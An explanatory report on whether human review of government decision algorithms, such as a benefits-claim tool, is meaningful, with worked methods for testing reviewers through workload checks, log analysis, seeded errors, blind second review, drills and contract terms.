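In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, draws a more radical conclusion from earlier evidence of this kind. He argues that people generally can't do what oversight policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice, reject good advice and apply their own biases when deciding which advice to follow.

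Green's main objection is that a government that wants to use an unreliable or controversial tool can answer its critics by adding a reviewer. The public feels safer, although the tool is no better and the reviewer catches few of its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can both blame the reviewer, who had the final say. In Green's view, a rule requiring human review can do more harm than having no rule, because without it the agency would have to defend the tool itself.

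Poland's system fits this account quite well. Advisers almost never used their right to overrule the computer, but having that right let the government present the profiling as advice.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human review it proposes will work. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

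Before using the tool on real claims, the benefits agency would have to show that reviewers can catch wrong refusals when they have ninety seconds per claim. If a trial showed that they can't, the agency would have to hire more reviewers, find a better tool or keep deciding claims by hand.

### The case for repairing review

Others accept much of Green's diagnosis but want to make reviewers more effective. The Supervisor's staff agree that oversight does not justify deploying a defective system. They recommend giving reviewers enough time, decent working conditions, proper training and a clear interface. They also recommend audits and feedback from affected people.

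Gaudeul and colleagues also want to move away from relying on individuals. They propose monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions for bias and checking overrides for signs of the reviewers' own prejudices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and screen design second, and says that overriding a system should not harm a reviewer's career.

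The best argument for repair is that approval before launch can't deal with individual circumstances. A public hearing might establish that the benefits tool is accurate on average and suitable for the job, but it can't reveal that one claimant's March payslip includes a one-off bonus. Somebody has to look at the file, and the Jobindex recruiters show that people can improve on an AI's suggestions when they have discretion. Green's process also depends on the people who run it. Elected officials may approve a harmful tool because it is popular or cheap, and a small council may not be able to produce the evidence he wants.

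The fixes tested so far have had modest effects. Traffic-light indicators and accuracy figures raised doctors' scores by about half as much as faulty advice had lowered them in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different AI models and aren't strictly comparable. Many of the other measures take staff time, which the buyer hoped to save. An agency can easily adopt the ones that take little time, such as a training module, without changing the workload.

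Green's demand for evidence is compatible with proposals to repair human review, since an agency can improve its review step and then test it. The main difference is that Green would keep the tool out of use until the results are in, while most repair proposals let the agency keep using it in the meantime, so claimants are harmed if the improvements don't work. That risk seems acceptable for a tool that sorts incoming post, but Green's approach is safer for one that can stop someone's whole income.

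## How a buyer can test whether review is real

Green would keep a tool out of use until the agency can show that review works. The benefits agency can collect most of that evidence with its own staff and records. Many organisations seem to find it hard to show that human involvement is more than a token, which emerged as a key challenge at a roundtable for the ICO's recruitment study. The agency should start with the cheapest test, because a bad result may make the expensive ones pointless.

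### The workload check

This check divides the reviewers' time by the number of cases. The figure of ninety seconds per claim was based on reviewers spending a full seven and a half hours on claims. With breaks, meetings and referrals, six hours is more realistic. Six reviewers then have 2,160 minutes for 1,800 claims, or 72 seconds per claim.

The agency also needs to know how long a proper review takes. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests going through the process several times with reviewers, using synthetic data if necessary. The agency could ask four experienced caseworkers to review 50 claims each with the tool, without a target, and write down what they relied on. If they typically need 8 minutes per claim, six reviewers can properly review 270 of the 1,800 daily claims, or 15%. Reviewing all of them would take 40 people, and reviewing only the 600 recommended refusals would take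 14.

The other 1,530 claims also raise a legal problem. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, a system counts as only partly automated if a person intervenes meaningfully in every decision. The agency could not claim this, however diligent its reviewers were.

Even 15% may be too high, because it assumes that people concentrate equally well for six hours. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, cites a study in which airport baggage screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Reading a claim file is a different task, so the ten-minute figure may not apply. The agency could check by timing some caseworkers late in the afternoon.

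The same arithmetic applies to much larger systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, whose automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' activity a week. People review about 50 of them, after software has filtered and summarised the rest. Even if those 50 reviews are excellent, they don't amount to human review of everything the monitors flag.

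### The log check

If the reviewers have enough time, the agency can check how they use it. In a month of 20 working days, the log will contain 36,000 claims. The agency should count how many refusals reviewers confirmed in under a minute and how many they confirmed without opening a document, rather than rely on the average review time, which is the least useful figure. It should also compare review times across the day. If a typical refusal takes two minutes to review at 10 a.m. and 25 seconds after 4 p.m., reviewers are probably rushing to clear the queue.

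Very short review times, like those reported at Cigna, are strong evidence that a review is not real. Long times are weaker evidence that a review is real, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

Next, the agency can compare reviewers. If the software assigns claims at random, each reviewer should get about the same number of wrong recommendations. Suppose five reviewers each change about 3% of recommendations and the sixth changes 0.2%. Over a month that is about 180 changes for each of the five and 12 for the sixth, a difference too large to be chance. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), a law firm's commentary, says monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its outputs. The agency would still need to read some of the files, since the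 other five might be changing correct recommendations.

Comparing types of claim can reveal even more. Suppose tests before launch showed that the tool is wrong on 20% of claims with handwritten payslips, and reviewers change 2% of its recommendations on those claims. Even if every change corrects an error, reviewers catch only one error in ten. The share of errors that reviewers catch cannot exceed the override rate divided by the tool's error rate. At the extreme, someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test.

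The agency should also read a sample of the recorded reasons. An entry such as "Payslip shows £1,200, tool used £12,000" is good evidence that somebody opened the payslip, unlike "Evidence considered" pasted 200 times. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such records with reviews of individual cases.

Successful appeals already provide a set of known errors. For each one, the agency can look up how long the first reviewer spent on the claim and what they opened. But the agency can't calculate a detection rate from appeals, since they include only errors that reviewers missed and claimants disputed.

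### What an override rate can hide

Managers often want a single figure, and the override rate is the easiest to get. It depends on three others:

- *e*, the share of AI outputs that are wrong
- *d*, the detection rate, or the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change

Reviewers correct a share *d* of the wrong outputs, which adds *e* × *d* to the override rate. The correct outputs make up 1 − *e* of the total, and reviewers wrongly change a share *f* of them. So:

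**override rate = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f***

Two very different offices can therefore report the same figure:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs (*e*) | 1% | 5% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 80% | 10% |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed (*f*) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Calculation | 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.002 | 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.005 |
| Override rate | About 1% | About 1% |
| All cases left with an uncorrected AI error, *e*(1 − *d*) | 0.2% | 4.5% |
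| The same, out of 1,800 claims a day | About 4 | 81 |

Both offices record about 18 overrides a day. In Office A, reviewers cut wrong decisions from 18 to about 7. In Office B, reviewers correct 9 errors and introduce 8 or 9 new ones, so claimants would do about as well without the reviewers.

A contract that requires an override rate of "at least 1%" would treat the two offices alike. To tell them apart, the agency has to measure the detection rate and the tool's error rate separately.

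### How airports test their screeners

The agency can measure the detection rate with seeded errors. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when they see something suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted picture.

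*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets detailed rules for these tests. In the version in force in January 2020, screeners get no warning of a test image but must get a message afterwards, even if they miss it. Each screener logs in with a unique identifier, and the system keeps individual results for at least 12 months. A named administrator manages the configuration, which only authorised people can access. If a system shows X-rays of whole bags that were never there, its image library must be large enough that a screener is reasonably unlikely to see the same bag twice in 12 months.

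In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on projected threats reflect their ability to detect real ones. They analysed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. For many of the screeners, they also had results from covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the projected threats were also more likely to pass the covert tests, with odds almost 50% higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in score.

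But screeners found a higher share of the projected threats than of the real ones, perhaps because some projections look artificial. The benefits agency should expect the same bias. Its seeded errors would be good for comparing this quarter with the last, but would probably overstate the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses annual proficiency reviews and covert tests with role players in addition to projected images.

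### Building and placing seeded errors

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI's judgement in science, provides a useful sequence for building a known error. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and then introduces one known change. At the benefits agency, this could work as follows:

1. A caseworker copies a closed claim and replaces everything that could identify the claimant.
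2. Two others decide the claim separately, without the tool. If they disagree, the agency discards it.
3. The caseworker changes one thing in the tool's output, such as reading a monthly income of £1,200 as £12,000, so that it recommends a refusal. The payslip stays as it was.
4. A fourth person confirms that a reviewer could find the error from the screen.
5. Software places the claim in the queue at a random time.

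The third step needs care, because an edit can change more than intended. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) altered one piece of evidence in each of thousands of rule-based cases. Three people then examined a random sample of 400 without seeing the expected answers or each other's answers, and discussed their disagreements afterward.

The agency should plant subtle errors as well as obvious ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 29% of the smallest planted errors, 55% of the largest and 44% overall. If the agency plants only incomes with an extra zero, it will learn little about whether reviewers notice when the system uses last year's threshold. The experts also often recognised a faulty output without changing their own rating, so the agency should count a planted error as caught only if the reviewer changes the result or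 refers the claim.

Nobody should lose money because of a test. Using a fictional claim is safer than putting a false recommendation on a real one. The fictional claim should have an identity number that no real person has and a bank account that can't receive money. Software should block letters and payments on it, whatever the reviewer decides. If the agency alters a recommendation on a real claim, it must hold the decision until someone has reviewed the claim again with the correct recommendation.

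The test administrator should keep a register of seeds outside the tool, where reviewers can't see it. At the end of each day, the administrator removes the finished seeds and confirms that the number placed equals the number removed plus the number still waiting. The agency must keep seeds out of its statistics and the vendor's training data. The duty manager needs a way to check the register. Otherwise, if a reviewer reports three seeds as a suspected fault, she could shut down a working tool.

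### Reading the results

Suppose the agency places 60 seeds in a quarter, about one every working day, and reviewers catch 45. The detection rate is 75%, but a different 60 seeds would have given a somewhat different rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 84%. If the tool is wrong on 90 claims a day, reviewers might be missing between 14 and 33 errors a day.

If reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors, they could still be missing about 5% of errors. This quick estimate is 3 divided by the number of seeded errors.

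The agency would need four times as many seeds to halve the uncertainty. If reviewers caught 180 of 240 seeds, the detection rate would again be 75%, with an interval of about 69% to 80%. The agency could reach 240 seeds by pooling a year's results, provided that the tool and the workload had not changed much.

The agency should also place some correct recommendations among the test claims. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get full marks.

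### Blind second review

In a blind second review, an experienced caseworker decides a claim again without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The agency then compares all three. If the second caseworker's decision differs from either of the others, a third person determines the right answer from the file. Because the test uses ordinary claims, it measures errors the tool makes in practice.

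Office B could have its caseworkers recheck a random sample of 400 claims from one month, which would take about 133 hours at 20 minutes each. Suppose they find that the tool was wrong on 20 claims, and that the first reviewers corrected two of those errors but introduced two new ones. The first review would then have left 20 wrong decisions, as many as if the office had accepted every recommendation.

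The sample gives an error rate of 5% for the tool, with an interval from about 3.3% to 7.6%. The detection rate is much less certain, because catching two out of 20 errors is compatible with a rate anywhere from 3% to 30%. The office can narrow that range by rechecking some of the roughly 360 overrides it has in a month. If a recheck of 100 finds that half were right, reviewers corrected about 180 errors across 36,000 claims. With an error rate between 3.3% and 7.6%, they caught between about 7% and 15% of the tool's errors, which is precise enough to conclude that the review is failing.

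The benefits agency may already have some of the data. If its reserve staff decide 2% of claims by hand to keep up their skills, the agency can run the tool on those claims without showing the staff its results. This would provide 720 comparisons a month at little extra cost, but they would test only the tool, because the regular reviewers never see those claims.

The sample must include claims that nobody reviewed. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the agency issues full approvals without review, a test of its reviewers won't detect underpayments among those approvals.

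*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of errors in US food benefits. When reviewers looked only at cases flagged by AI and corrected 60% of the real errors among them, 17 jurisdictions reached the target. Perfect correction raised that number to 21. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised it to 24, even with the 60% correction rate. These are modelled results, but they suggest that buyers should check which cases their reviewers look at before trying to perfect the corrections.

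### Hiding or altering the recommendation

When a reviewer misses a seeded error, the agency can't tell whether the tool misled them or they would have got the claim wrong anyway. To find out, it can make three versions of each of the 60 test claims: one with the wrong recommendation, one with the right recommendation and one with none. Each version has a different name and address so that colleagues don't recognise a claim they have discussed. Software assigns the three versions at random to three different reviewers.

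Suppose the right decision on every claim is approval, and the results are as follows:

| What the reviewer saw | Right decisions out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The right recommendation | 60 |
| No recommendation | 54 |
| The wrong recommendation | 45 |

Reviewers got six of 60 claims wrong without the tool and 15 of 60 wrong when it gave a wrong recommendation, so the tool probably caused about nine of those 15 mistakes. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, though with so few claims the true effect could be anywhere between about 2 and 28 points. A real set of claims should also include some that reviewers ought to refuse, so that approving everything doesn't earn a high score.

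The results also suggest what to fix. If reviewers do badly without a recommendation, they need training or better information. If they do well without it but follow it when it is wrong, the agency should look at the pace of work, the screen and any penalties for overrides. If they approve 60, 30 and 0 claims, the recommendation effectively determines the decision.

### Escalation and shutdown drills

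The tests so far concern individual claims. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing and failure modes also need to be evaluated directly. For the agency, that means checking what happens after a reviewer notices a fault and whether a manager can stop the tool.

In an escalation drill, the administrator places three seeds with the same misread payslip in three reviewers' queues on one morning. Three similar errors in a day should trigger a report. Suppose the day goes like this:

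| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:40 | A reviewer corrects the third error |
| 14:20 | Somebody reports a suspected fault |
| 15:00 | The duty manager stops the tool for handwritten payslips |
| 17:50 | The vendor starts investigating |

The manager and the vendor both met their time limits of two and four hours, because those limits ran from the report. But it had taken three hours and 40 minutes for anyone to connect the three errors. With 90 handwritten payslips arriving over a working day, about 50 more claims would have gone through the faulty tool before the manager stopped it. The agency should therefore measure every interval, including the one before the report. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar measures for AI companies, covering the time from an AI agent's action to a flag, a review and a fix, and the share of seeded flaws that reviewers miss.

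The agency should tell the manager by the end of the drill that the fault was planted, or she may needlessly leave claimants waiting overnight. It can tell the vendor at the same time, because a vendor that knows beforehand will have an engineer ready.

A shutdown drill tests whether the agency can stop the tool without losing claims. The half-day tests of the manual procedure can include this drill if someone records the time between the order to stop and the tool's last recommendation, then checks that every pending claim is in the manual queue. If 640 claims were pending and staff can find only 610, 30 people may be waiting for decisions that nobody at the agency knows are due. The agency should sometimes hold the drill when the usual duty manager is away, because her deputy may never have used the control.

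A half-day drill is too short to show whether the agency could manage for a week. The ICO's audit toolkit suggests agreeing in advance how long a fallback will be used while developers repair the system. The agency can estimate how quickly a backlog would grow over that period from the number of claims staff decide during the drill.

### Objections to testing reviewers

Reviewers may reasonably resent an employer that gives them 72 seconds per claim and then plants errors to catch them out. The agency can avoid most of the deception by telling them that tests happen and why, but not when. Airport screeners, for example, know that their performance is monitored with projected images. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends mystery shopping with deliberately wrong outputs, but warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly.

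For that reason, the agency should use the results to judge its arrangements, not to discipline individuals. Ten seeds per reviewer each quarter are also too few to compare individuals reliably, since a reviewer who catches six may just have had harder ones than a colleague who catches nine. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 test images per screener to reach the minimum standard of reliability for comparing performance. Experts recommend a higher standard when results have consequences for a person, and reaching it took an average of 214 images. At ten seeds a quarter, that would take the agency more than five years.

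Reviewers may also learn to recognise tests. At the airport, the average score rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or become familiar with the images. They advise replacing more images, starting with the easiest, when the average approaches 90%. The benefits agency can check its log for this problem. If reviewers spend four minutes on seeds and 40 seconds on similar claims, they are recognising the seeds. Blind review gives a second check. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeds but only two of 20 real errors, the seeds are too easy or too obvious.

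Review is harder to test when the tool rarely makes mistakes. If it is wrong on one claim in 10,000, the agency would see a real error about every six working days and need well over a year to collect 60. Reviewers would also get little practice, and people are less likely to notice things that rarely occur. Seeds can give reviewers practice and let the agency measure how many errors they catch. But seeding would make errors several times more common than usual, so reviewers would probably miss more of the real ones than the test suggests. With a tool that accurate, the agency might reasonably spend less on reviewing every claim and more on appeals.

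The hardest objection concerns decisions without an agreed right answer, such as which of two good candidates to interview. Benefit rules settle most claims, but some depend on judgement. The agency can leave claims out of the seeded tests if experienced caseworkers disagree about them, but it then learns only how reviewers handle clear cases. It should also record how often two caseworkers disagree when both decide blind. If they disagree on 10% of difficult claims, a reviewer who disagrees with them at the same rate has not necessarily done anything wrong.

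A buyer can test how much the system's recommendation influences reviewers by altering it, even when nobody can say which answer is right. An employer could show one group of managers an application marked green and another group the same application marked red. If far more managers choose to interview the candidate when the application is marked green, the colour is influencing their decision.

Testing also takes staff time:

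| Test | Hours |
|---|---|
| Timing 200 reviews for the workload check | 27, once a year |
| Analysing the log | 12 a quarter |
| Building and checking 60 test claims, at 90 minutes each | 90 a quarter |
| Blind review of 400 claims | 133, twice a year |
| Rechecking 100 overrides | 33, twice a year |

Testing averages about 190 hours a quarter, not counting drills. The six reviewers work 2,160 hours in that time, so testing adds about 9%. A small council might not be able to afford this, but it could share test claims with others that use the same tool. An agency that can properly review only 15% of its claims should spend its money on reviewers before it builds any test claims.

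### Test results as contract terms

Some of these tests need the vendor's help because only the vendor can change the tool to accept fictional claims or hide a recommendation. The contract terms also depend on who employs the reviewers. The agency can't reasonably blame the vendor for the workload of agency staff, but it can hold the vendor to a detection rate if the vendor supplies the reviewers.

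| Term | If the agency employs the reviewers | If the vendor employs them |
|---|---|---|
| Log fields | Everything in Annex F, plus the queue length and whether the screen showed a recommendation | The same, plus each reviewer's hours and number of claims |
| Threshold | 80% detection, in the agency's published policy | 80% detection, in the contract |
| Frequency | Seeds every quarter, blind review and drills twice a year, and extra seeds after a major update | The same, plus a round of seeds before reviewers handle real claims |
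| Access | The agency can place and remove test claims itself and export the raw log within one working day | The same, and the vendor may not tell its reviewers which claims are tests |
| Consequence of failure | The agency cuts the daily number of claims per reviewer, and the vendor repairs faults in the screen without charge | The vendor pays for a fresh review of recent refusals, and the agency may end the contract after two failures |

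The threshold needs to allow for chance. A team that catches 80% of errors on average would catch fewer than 48 of 60 seeded errors about four times in ten, so a simple cutoff of 48 would often fail a good team. The contract could instead count 55 or more as a pass and 41 or fewer as a failure, because those results put the whole confidence interval above or below 80%. Any result in between, including 45, would lead to another round of seeded errors.

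The parties must also agree on what they are measuring. Some US airports use private screeners, who must match or exceed the performance of federal ones. GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) found that TSA did not monitor the two groups separately, which made it hard to know whether the contractors met that standard over time. Defense Daily reports that GAO also couldn't review absenteeism, staff turnover and injury rates, because TSA neither validated the contractors' data nor required them to use TSA's measures. The buying agency should therefore define "caught", "review time" and "override" in the contract, and calculate the results itself from the raw log.

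A vendor that employs the reviewers should not create the test claims. In the UK, an outside company, QinetiQ, creates and manages the projected threat images for cabin baggage, according to its own account, *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. The benefits agency could hire a similar specialist or use its reserve staff. The contract should prohibit the vendor from trying to identify test claims in the log and from treating them differently.

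When reviewers miss many seeds, the agency and the vendor will probably disagree about the cause. To settle this, the contract could require them to examine the missed claims together within ten working days. The vendor would have to repair the screen if the payslip was missing from it, and the agency would have to change the workload if the payslip was there but reviewers had no time to open it.

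Missed seeds also cast doubt on past decisions. If reviewers missed 12 of 15 seeded errors involving handwritten payslips, the agency should have experienced staff reopen recent refusals of that type, without waiting for appeals. Until it corrects the problem and repeats the test, it should hold new refusals of that type for a full review. It should also stop telling those claimants that an officer has checked the tool's recommendation.
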